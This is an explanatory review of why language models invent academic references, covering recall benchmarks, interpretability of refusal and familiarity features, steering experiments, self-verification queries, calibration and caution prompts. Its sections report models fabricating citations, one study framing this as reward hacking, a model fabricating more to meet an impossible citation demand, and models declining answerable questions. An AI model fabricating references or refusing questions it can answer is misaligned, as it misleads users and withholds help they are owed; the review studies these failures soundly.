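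Li sorted the 1,400 questions into seven levels of difficulty using six models of increasing size. A question went into the third level, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second didn't. The seventh level held questions that all six got wrong. A model's score is its average across the levels, with no penalty for wrong answers.

In the revised paper, from mid-2026, GPT-4o scored 65.4%, GPT-4.1 77.2%, Claude Fable 5 80.5% and GPT-5.5 82.6%. Progress on the sixth level was much faster, from 43.9% for GPT-5 to 67.4% for GPT-5.5. The best models still answered only about 22% to 28% of the seventh-level questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. None of the questions asked for a complete reference, so the scores show growth in models' general knowledge of obscure facts, and their recall of references may have improved by a different amount.

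Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Opus 4.8 got 61.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 got 73.5%. Li thinks this is mainly because Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often, and a refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. The first version of the paper penalised wrong answers. *papetoast's Shortforms* copied scores from that version, in which GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 5.5 points. The revised version removed the penalty and the ambiguous questions, and GPT-5.5 leads by 12.8 points in it.

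Knowing more facts is also different from making fewer false statements. For the questions that each model failed to answer correctly in the three hardest levels, Li counted how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The share was 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5. Niimi tested GPT-4.1, so his results come from a model that almost never declined to answer obscure questions.

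Model size accounts for most of the improvement in recall. Among models whose size is public, recall rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Models of the same size released between 2023 and 2026 showed no clear improvement over time, and this finding held up in several further checks by Sturb and LawrenceC. A small model released in 2026 should therefore recall about as many obscure facts as one of the same size from 2023. Sturb and LawrenceC also found that the paper's estimates for commercial models whose size is secret were unsound, and their corrections cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion.

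One anecdote suggests that the largest models can now recall papers with even fewer citations. In 2026, a researcher asked Claude Fable 5, with search turned off, about their own 2024 paper, which had 11 citations. They reported that it recalled nearly all the technical details and could paraphrase large parts of the paper sentence by sentence. This surprised them so much that they gave a 10% chance that the model had a hidden search tool. This is one person's judgement of one paper, and a model that can recall a paper's argument could still get its page numbers wrong. But 11 citations is far below the 90 at which Niimi thought GPT-4.1 was starting to recall references.

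### Why the remaining errors are harder to anticipate

When a model correctly recalled only famous papers, a reader could distrust every obscure reference and usually be right. That rule is less useful for a model that recalls many obscure papers. Whether it recalls a particular one may depend on how many web pages repeated its details or whether its author shares a name with someone else, and the reader can't easily check either.

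Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 obscure references wrong. A reader who assumes they are all wrong will be right 90 times. If the model gets 50 wrong, assuming they are all wrong or all correct will be right only 50 times. If it gets 5 wrong, assuming they are all correct will be right 95 times. The reader is better off overall with fewer mistakes, but has to check about 20 references to find each one.

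The mistakes that remain can also be harder to notice. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with the wrong authors, as it often did for Topaz and colleagues, a search for the title would have seemed to confirm the reference. Models can also misremember famous papers. GPT-4.1 gave Niimi a reference to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which doesn't exist. It seems to have merged two well-known papers by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, from 2014 and 2020, with the wording of a survey. The 2020 paper has 19,612 citations, so checking only obscure references would have missed this mistake.

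Studies have measured the growth in recall and the weak link between citations and recognition, but the claim that errors become harder to anticipate as recall improves is an inference from those results. Niimi tested only one model, and Li's recognition rates average over 140 models of very different sizes, so neither shows whether citation counts predict errors less well for recent models than for older ones. Testing this would require asking older and newer models about the same obscure papers and comparing how well citation counts predict each model's mistakes. The inference could be wrong if newer models also get better at declining to answer when they can't recall a paper.

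## Inside a model that credits a known researcher with someone else's paper

Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, the prompt "Name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy." Haiku replied that one notable paper by Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, was "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is real and famous, but Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton wrote it. When the researchers made the same request about Josh Batson, a member of their team who is much less famous than Karpathy, Haiku apologised and wrote that it could not "confidently name a specific paper" by him.

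In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined what happened inside Haiku in both cases. They wanted to know why it started to answer in one case when it had declined to answer about Batson. They weren't surprised that it guessed a famous deep learning paper once it had started to answer.

### Tracing an answer through the model

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers and updates those numbers in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a network that processes the information at each position. Individual MLP units are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things.

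Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's MLPs, made of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature is a pattern of activity inside a model, and many features match something people can name, such as Texas. The researchers label a feature by reading text that activates it.

They then draw an attribution graph for one prompt, which shows how features raise or lower one another's activity and the probability of the next word. For "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". But the graph describes the substitute, so it only suggests what Haiku does. To check, the researchers raise or suppress the same features in Haiku itself and see what it writes. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, Haiku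 answered "Sacramento".

### Declining by default

When Haiku was run as a plain text-completion program, without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is unfamiliar, so any sport would be a guess. In the chat format, Haiku replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

In the attribution graph for the first word of that apology, features related to sports promoted naming a sport, while features that Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features promoted an apology and had the stronger effect. The "can't answer" features got much of their input from features that respond to the chat format itself, which suggests that Haiku declines by default in any chat. "Unknown name" features also contributed to the apology, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

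Haiku can answer a question only if something switches this default off. In a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated known-entity features, which signal a familiar name, and related "known answer" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball". None of the "known answer" features was active in the prompt about Batson, so the default stayed on. Several were active in the prompt about Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and Haiku answered.

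These features remove an obstacle to answering without supplying the answer. Once Haiku has written "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", a title has to follow, even if Haiku didn't learn to link Karpathy with any particular title. Lindsey and colleagues infer that Haiku then made a plausible guess based on his field. They don't report whether it could name one of his real papers if asked differently. Haiku may have learned a correct title but produced a more famous one instead.

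### Changing the features

Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the features in several prompts.

| Subject of the prompt | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Raise known-entity and "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Suppress "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" |
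| Michael Jordan's sport | Raise "unknown name" features | Does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress known-entity and "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

The two results about papers are good evidence that these features affect whether Haiku answers. Raising the features turned an honest refusal into false recall, and the effect grew as the researchers raised them further. Suppressing them did the reverse.

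The failure to make Haiku decline the Jordan question fits less well. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. So the Karpathy case shows one way a model can produce a false reference, but not how often false references arise this way.

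### Known-entity features in other models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in three smaller models that anyone can download: two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

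They then gave each feature a score for how well it picked out known entities:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active for 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. For unknown-entity features, they reversed the subtraction. In each case, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four entity types was highest. In the smaller Gemma model, the known-entity feature was active for "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

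To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal state:

new state = old state + α × d

Here d is the list of numbers that represents the feature, and α sets the steering strength. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities. The smaller Gemma model normally declined some of them, and steering with the unknown-entity feature made it decline nearly all. Steering with the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to answer questions about.

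The features came from the base version of Gemma, before post-training, yet they also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. Post-training therefore seems to use a signal that pretraining had already created.

The features also affected how the model retrieves facts. Some of Gemma's attention heads copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins, and they attended less to unfamiliar names. Raising the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less even to familiar names. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't have found this effect with attribution graphs, because their method takes attention patterns as given.

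### Does the model normally use these features?

Strong steering might change a model's behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the features Ferrando and colleagues had found in the smaller Gemma model. Strong steering again made the model decline more questions about unknown entities, 79% instead of 33%. But when they set the unknown-entity feature near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary questions, and only at the entity's name, refusals rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it far beyond that range, at the same place, raised refusals by 12 points.

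Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities. Gemma declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from one question in each pair to the other reproduced only 12% of that difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

Another test compared two names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Gemma's answers were right 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used the common name. Copying the model's entire internal state at the name from one version of the question to the other recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. So something in the state at the name helps the model answer, but this feature accounts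 for little of that help.

Che and Li got better results in Llama 3.1 8B with a broader pattern, the direction given by the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown entities. When they copied each unknown entity's position along this direction into a question about a known one, the change reproduced 89% of the natural difference in refusals. The reverse change, which made an unknown entity look familiar, removed only 7% of the difference, perhaps because Llama also carries the same information elsewhere. In Gemma, the first change reproduced 27% of the difference and the reverse removed 61%.

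This weakens the case for any single known-entity feature. Some of the doubt also applies to Haiku, because Lindsey and colleagues needed unusually large changes too. But they changed groups of features, which together may carry more of the signal than one feature does.

Later experiments differ on how well steering a model's sense of familiarity controls whether it refuses to answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Google's Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction while it answered questions about athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent, made-up biographies. But *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that four models separated real from fake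 entities perfectly in their internal representations, yet steering along the separating direction either barely changed their behaviour or made them fabricate more. Researchers therefore can't always use a signal that detects unfamiliar names to make a model decline to answer.

### When the push to decline comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Their 3,000 questions came from three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions were about unsolved problems or future events, and others came with a passage that didn't contain the answer.

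Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token it could write. Nguyen and colleagues compare two of these scores:

Δ = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

They list 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear". The model is about to answer if Δ is at or above zero, its answering threshold. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

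When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, Δ was lower for the unanswerable one about 81% of the time, averaged over the models and collections. Δ therefore separated the two kinds of question fairly well, but it was still above the threshold for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered them.

Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to selected attention heads and MLPs, and tuned the gates to find which parts mattered. They call these parts the commit-abstain circuit. It made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's parts, with a median of 5.2%. When they added up the contributions layer by layer, the total rose towards an answer over the first 80% of the layers, even for unanswerable questions that the model eventually declined. It then fell sharply for those questions, but kept rising for a while for the ones the model answered.

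One of their examples is the question of whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes. The MLP in one layer added 8.27 to Δ, and although several later parts lowered it, the final value was 7.94. The collection labels this question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but "yes" is a reasonable reply. At least some of the "false" answers in this experiment are therefore less clearly wrong than a false reference.

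Nguyen and colleagues next multiplied the outputs of some of these parts. Tripling the outputs of the parts they label abstention-promoting cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%. Tripling those of the commitment-promoting parts cut the share of answerable questions that the models declined from 32.0% to 21.0%. Larger multipliers nearly eliminated these mistaken refusals but could not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push to abstain comes late and is often too weak to reverse the push to answer.

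The labels on the parts make that conclusion less certain. In effect, a part counts as commitment-promoting if it adds more to Δ on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A part that lowers Δ by 0.3 on answerable questions and by 1.5 on unanswerable ones does what a useful abstention signal should do, but it would count as commitment-promoting because −0.3 is greater than −1.5. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts made the models answer more often rather than less, with 31.7% of test questions switching from abstention to an answer and only 3.4% switching the other way. The layer-by-layer totals don't depend on these labels, so they are better evidence that the push to abstain comes late.

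The contributions of the individual parts also contain information that the models don't fully use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to decide from these contributions whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time and wrongly declined 12.7% of answerable questions. Deciding by the sign of Δ was right 69.2% of the time and wrongly declined 32.0% of answerable questions.

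### Where the three accounts agree and differ

All three studies found that a model can answer even when it contains a signal that it should decline. They also separate the choice to answer from the recall of a fact. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) adds evidence that the two are separate. Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal changed the opening words of most of its wrong answers, but only about a third of those new openings led to an actual refusal. Steering it the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers correct.

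The accounts differ on what happens by default. In Haiku, the chat format activates a refusal, and a familiar name suppresses it. In the ten models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the push to answer builds up first and the push to abstain comes later. The difference may come from the models, the questions or the methods. Nguyen and colleagues used both answerable and unanswerable questions but, as they state, studied false answers only to the unanswerable ones. A question about an obscure paper has an answer, even if the model never learned it, so we can't use their numbers to estimate how often this mechanism produces false references.

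Many models don't seem to decline by default. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of 153 obscure questions wrong and declined none of them, although the answers were probably in its training data. All 147 of its refusals were for questions about events after its training data ended. In the study of familiarity steering, Brzezinka recorded no refusals in 1,600 answers from each of three other models, although all three had an internal signal that separated real from invented entities. Gemma-4-12B declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. Post-training probably accounts for much of this variation, so we can't assume that another chatbot works like Haiku.

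### A familiar author and an obscure paper

If a model works like Haiku, the mechanism suggests that it is most likely to give a false reference when asked for an obscure paper by a familiar author. The name is enough to set off an answer, but the model may not have learned the title. If the author and the paper are both famous, the model will probably recall the title. If the author is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the default refusal, so the model will probably decline.

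An earlier study of Polish models shows that a model can recognise a name and still fail to describe the person correctly. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four versions of the Bielik model who various athletes were. Measurements of the models' internal activity distinguished famous athletes from real but obscure ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest version. But that version did not describe any of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for only 19. The marking was strict, partly because it penalised answers that the length limit had cut off. Under more lenient marking, the numbers rose to 6 and 33. The models declined to answer only twice across 2,520 responses, a third of which were about invented people.

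None of the three main studies systematically tested the hard case, an obscure paper by a familiar author. Lindsey and colleagues traced one prompt about a familiar researcher, which let Haiku name any of his papers. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities about which a model got only one fact right, although these are closer to the hard case than the entities they kept.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal tied to the particular answer. In an earlier small Gemma chat model, they excluded refusals and searched for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one also responded to text about unknown or undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it identified the wrong one about 73% of the time. A model could use a signal like this to decline to give a title even when it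 recognises the author, but at that accuracy it would either miss many false titles or withhold many correct ones.

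## Asking the model whether the reference it gave is real

Reading a model's internal signals requires access to its weights, but anyone can ask a chatbot whether the paper it just cited exists. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested how well such questions identify made-up references.

The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Each model listed five "existing references" on each of 200 computer science topics, for a total of 1,000 titles per model. The researchers searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four computer scientists also checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with Bing on all 100, and the others on 99 each. By the Bing test, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and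 the largest Llama model 66.2%.

The researchers then used two kinds of query to ask each model about the titles it had generated. The direct query asked whether the work exists, in one of three wordings: a plain question, one that added that a language model had generated the title, and one that also listed other titles for comparison. They asked each question ten times, and the score was the share of yes answers.

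An indirect query asks the model who wrote the work. Researchers asked this three times in separate conversations, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The same model then rated the overlap between each pair of author lists from 0 to 100%, and the score was the average of these ratings. The idea comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and compare the details.

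### Two titles, five answers each

The example below uses two titles from the paper. "Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning" is a real textbook by Christopher Bishop. "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" appears to be invented, although Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff wrote a textbook with nearly the same name. The author lists for the survey come from the paper, but the two sets of five answers are hypothetical.

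| Attempt | Authors given for the textbook | Authors given for the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop | Gelles, Moitra, Sahai |
| 2 | Bishop | Rao, Yehudayoff |
| 3 | Bishop | Gelles, Moitra, Sahai |
| 4 | Bishop | Braverman, Garg, Pankratov, Weinstein |
| 5 | Bishop | No author list |
| Agreement score | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Five answers form ten pairs. All ten match for the textbook, so it scores 10/10. For the survey, only attempts 1 and 3 match, so it scores 1/10. An answer without an author list is counted as having no overlap with the others.

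A yes-or-no question can miss this invention. The title sounds like a real survey, so "yes" is a likely answer every time, and the model doesn't have to produce any detail that could vary. With an open question, the chance that two independent answers match is

P(match) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

where each p is the probability of one possible author list. If the model gives the right authors with a probability of 0.9, two answers will match at least 81% of the time. If it has no memory of the paper and 20 author lists are equally likely, two answers will match only 5% of the time.

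### How well the questions worked

Agrawal and colleagues measured discrimination, which is how well a signal separates what a model can answer from what it can't. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Random guessing would get an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would get 1.

For GPT-4, asking indirectly, about the authors, had no advantage over the plain direct question (AUC 0.878 versus 0.887). The indirect query did beat all three direct wordings for ChatGPT and the largest Llama model. Neither method worked well on the smaller Llama models. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best results for every model.

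The paper lists indirect scores for 30 real and 30 invented titles from GPT-4. Twenty-six of the invented titles scored 0, and 19 of the real ones scored 1. Keeping only titles that scored at least 0.5 would retain 21 of the real ones and 3 of the invented ones. If those rates held for all 1,000 titles, this filter would keep about 372 real titles and 47 invented ones. The share of invented titles would fall from 47% to 11%, but the filter would also discard about 160 real titles.

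Many of the lost titles would probably be obscure, since a model may have learned a title without learning who wrote it. GPT-4 gave no consistent authors for "High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing", which is real, and 8 of 30 real titles from ChatGPT scored 0. Scores in the middle are ambiguous too, because a real paper could score low if a model invents its co-authors, as many did for Topaz and colleagues, and the names vary.

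### When the false answer stays the same

GPT-4 also invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". When asked three times who wrote it, it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman every time. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and the invented title was similar enough to produce their names. By the formula above, an author list with a probability of 0.9 matches itself equally often whether it is true or false.

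Invented titles can also be stable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early study in which ChatGPT, when prompted again, returned the same fabricated titles with different years and identifiers. Anyone who compared only the titles would have concluded that the model remembered real papers, because the inconsistencies were in the other details.

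In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied stable errors on trivia and science questions, where the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples were all the same wrong answer, regardless of wording. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors, or slightly more.

They then compared ways of detecting the errors in four models. A method based on agreement between samples had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for stable ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true also did worse on stable errors (AUC 0.53 to 0.75), but it beat the agreement method in seven of eight comparisons. This may help explain why Agrawal and colleagues got their best results by combining the two kinds of question.

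Agrawal and colleagues argue that if a model can identify references it made up, the problem may lie partly in how it generates answers, not in what it learned. Their results support this where the answers vary, but not for the Hillier and Lieberman book, because further questions about its authors only produced the same false answer.

### Comparing answers from ten models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested agreement on a much larger scale, with ten small and mid-range models without access to search. Naser asked them for at least eight papers on each of 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. One version of the prompt was for the most influential papers and another was for advances since 2020, and Naser ran each three times.

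Naser looked up the resulting references in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% and the authors and year for 20% each. References that scored below 80 counted as hallucinated. The table also shows the rates with a looser cut-off of 65.

| Model | Score below 80 | Score below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
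| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The looser cut-off gives a better estimate of the share of fabricated references. Naser used a model with web search to check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found 71 to be real. Counting references in that range as real lowers the fabrication rate across all ten models from 41.7% to 17.4%.

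Agreement between models was a strong sign that a reference existed. Titles that only one model gave matched a database record 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. Repeating the request to a single model worked almost as well. References that appeared in only one of three attempts were real 28.6% of the time, while those that appeared at least twice were real 88.9% of the time.

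These figures may overstate how well agreement works when models cite papers from memory. Some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of candidate papers and told the model to pick five, and the audit's 69,557 references come from the responses to all the prompts. Models that choose from the same list will often name the same real papers, which would raise agreement and accuracy. Including those papers would also explain why the overall hallucination rate, 41.7%, is well below the rates Naser reports for recent papers (74.1%) and influential ones (55.0%).

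Another of Naser's conclusions, that models don't produce references unless asked, has little support, because the prompts in that test told the models not to cite any papers.

Models are also more likely to agree on famous work. The median real reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model. About one in six of the titles that only one model gave was real, and keeping only titles that more than one model gave would discard all of these real ones. A lack of agreement is therefore weak evidence that an obscure paper doesn't exist.

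Different models can agree on a false answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often pick the same wrong option, especially if they come from the same company or are both fairly accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

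Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate how often models share errors, because they offer only a few wrong answers, while a reference's title can be wrong in countless ways. Tan and colleagues used open questions and found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. So when a model keeps giving the same answer, asking a different company's model is likely to reveal more than asking the same one again.

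### Asking newer models directly

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked twelve models without search access whether each of 1,119 computer science references was valid. The false references included fabricated and corrupted ones, most of which the researchers had made by altering real references. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | False references flagged | Real references wrongly flagged |
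|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

DeepSeek V3.2 flagged as many false references as the Claude models, but only because it flagged most references, real or false. Nearly all the models did worst on real papers listed with another paper's authors and on titles that were wrong by a word or two.

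Many models also treated unfamiliar papers as fake. On a separate set of references, with real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%. Obscure papers may cause the same problem, although Kim and colleagues didn't test this. Rewording the question changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

The chance that a warning is right depends on where the reference came from. If 35% of the references in a chatbot's reply are false, about 75% of warnings would be right, given how often Sonnet 4.6 flags false and real references. At the same rates, about 10% would be right for a published paper where only 2% of the references are false.

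*CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for references that *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had collected from real manuscripts and checked. Answering from memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna flagged only 120 of 467 false references (26%), but wrongly flagged just 54 of 2,889 real ones (2%).

Part of the reason may be that the mistakes were subtle. Tong and colleagues examined 423 of the false references and found that 185 had only the authors wrong. One gave the title of a real paper about molecules, but seven of the ten authors it listed had not worked on that paper. GPT-5.6 Luna accepted the reference and wrote that the author list matched.

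Both experiments tested models on references from other sources, while Agrawal and colleagues tested each model on references it had generated. Fake references may be harder for a model to detect when it generated them itself, because they are made of words to which it assigned a high probability.

### Stated and internal confidence

A user can ask the model how confident it is instead of asking for a yes or no. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which articles of two data-protection laws covered different matters. The models could reply that no such article existed or that they were unsure. They did very well on the European Union's law but gave mostly wrong articles for Saudi Arabia's, which probably appears much less often in training text.

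Stated confidence in false citations averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was at least 0.8 for 91.1% of them. It averaged 0.95 for correct answers, so no cut-off could remove most of the false citations without also removing most of the correct ones. The citations were to article numbers in laws, not to papers, but the task is similar because the model must recall an arbitrary detail of a little-known text.

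*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families usually stated more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers (AUC 0.28 to 0.36). But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found stated confidence informative in both models it tested, and more useful than agreement between separate answers, because those answers often repeated the same error. Rewording the request without changing its meaning still shifted the confidence enough to change which answers passed a cut-off.

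The best recent models do better when they judge a reference that someone else supplies. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7, but 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that is well calibrated on supplied references may not be equally well calibrated on references it has just written.

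Tan and colleagues also trained a small network to detect errors from a model's internal activity. On stable errors, its AUC was 0.69 to 0.79, even when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The network's AUC rose to between 0.79 and 0.88 when they also gave it the internal activity of a second model reading the answer. Tan and colleagues didn't test references, and someone using a commercial chatbot can't see its internal activity.

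## Telling the model to say when it is not sure

Kalai and colleagues open their 2025 paper with an example in which they ask a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and add, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." They tried this three times in May 2025 on DeepSeek-V3, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

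The prompt is an incomplete invitation to admit doubt, because it specifies what to write if the model knows the date but not if it doesn't. It also requires a bare date, which rules out a vaguer answer such as "sometime in autumn". Anyone who saw all three answers would know not to trust any of them, but DeepSeek-V3 produced each one in a separate attempt, so it couldn't compare them.

Adding "if you know" to a prompt can also fail when the question doesn't depend on an obscure fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, again asking for a number only if it knew. In ten trials, it always answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

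### Tests on references

To measure how a caution prompt affects references, researchers would have to ask the same model for the same papers with and without the prompt, and count the correct references, the false ones and the refusals. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) comes closest. Its preregistered design compares a neutral prompt with one that signals that citations are expected and one that permits abstention, using models from before and after post-training. One of the post-trained models, a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, fabricated about 49% of its citations. But the paper's breakdowns by field and by type of question pool the two kinds of model, so they reveal little about how permission to abstain affects a finished chatbot.

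Other experiments included a caution but had no version without it. Naser gave ten models a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request, with the line "Only cite papers you are confident exist", but the models also had to name at least eight papers. More than half of the references still failed the database check, both for foundational papers and for recent ones, though some failed only because of wrong details. All ten models did worse on recent papers, by 12 to 24 percentage points. The line may have prevented other failures, but the audit can't show how many. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave uncertain fields blank, but also didn't test a prompt without that instruction.

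The effect of telling a model to say when it is unsure probably depends heavily on the model. Li's prompt about researchers also invited models to admit ignorance. On the hardest questions of all kinds, GPT-4.1 still nearly always guessed when it couldn't answer correctly, while the small versions of GPT-5 nearly always declined.

An instruction to admit uncertainty can also conflict with the rest of the prompt. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), models had to write a section on six subtopics using four real papers, with at least one citation for every subtopic. The papers didn't cover all six, so the models couldn't meet this demand honestly. One version of the system prompt prohibited fabrication and told the model to mark unsupported subtopics with a placeholder. The paper reports that the more capable model fabricated more, and attributes this to its greater effort to meet the impossible demand.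 The models were given the papers, so this didn't test recall, but asking for eight references on a small topic creates a similar conflict.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) compares five kinds of prompt in four models. In one condition, the models gave between 7.4 and 8.0 references per claim, even though fewer of them could be verified. With no added constraints, Claude Sonnet gave five references per claim. An automatic check found 38% of them, classed 16% as fabricated and left 46% unresolved. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references from across the experiment by hand and found that 16 were fabricated. If the same proportion held for Claude Sonnet, about 37% of its references would be fabricated.

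### Where caution prompts help

The best evidence that caution prompts work comes from tests on other tasks. In most of these tests, the model should decline because the question has no good answer or the accompanying text doesn't contain it. This is only analogous to asking for an obscure paper, because a model can often tell from reading a passage that the answer is missing, but it can't tell from a request for a paper whether it retained the title from training.

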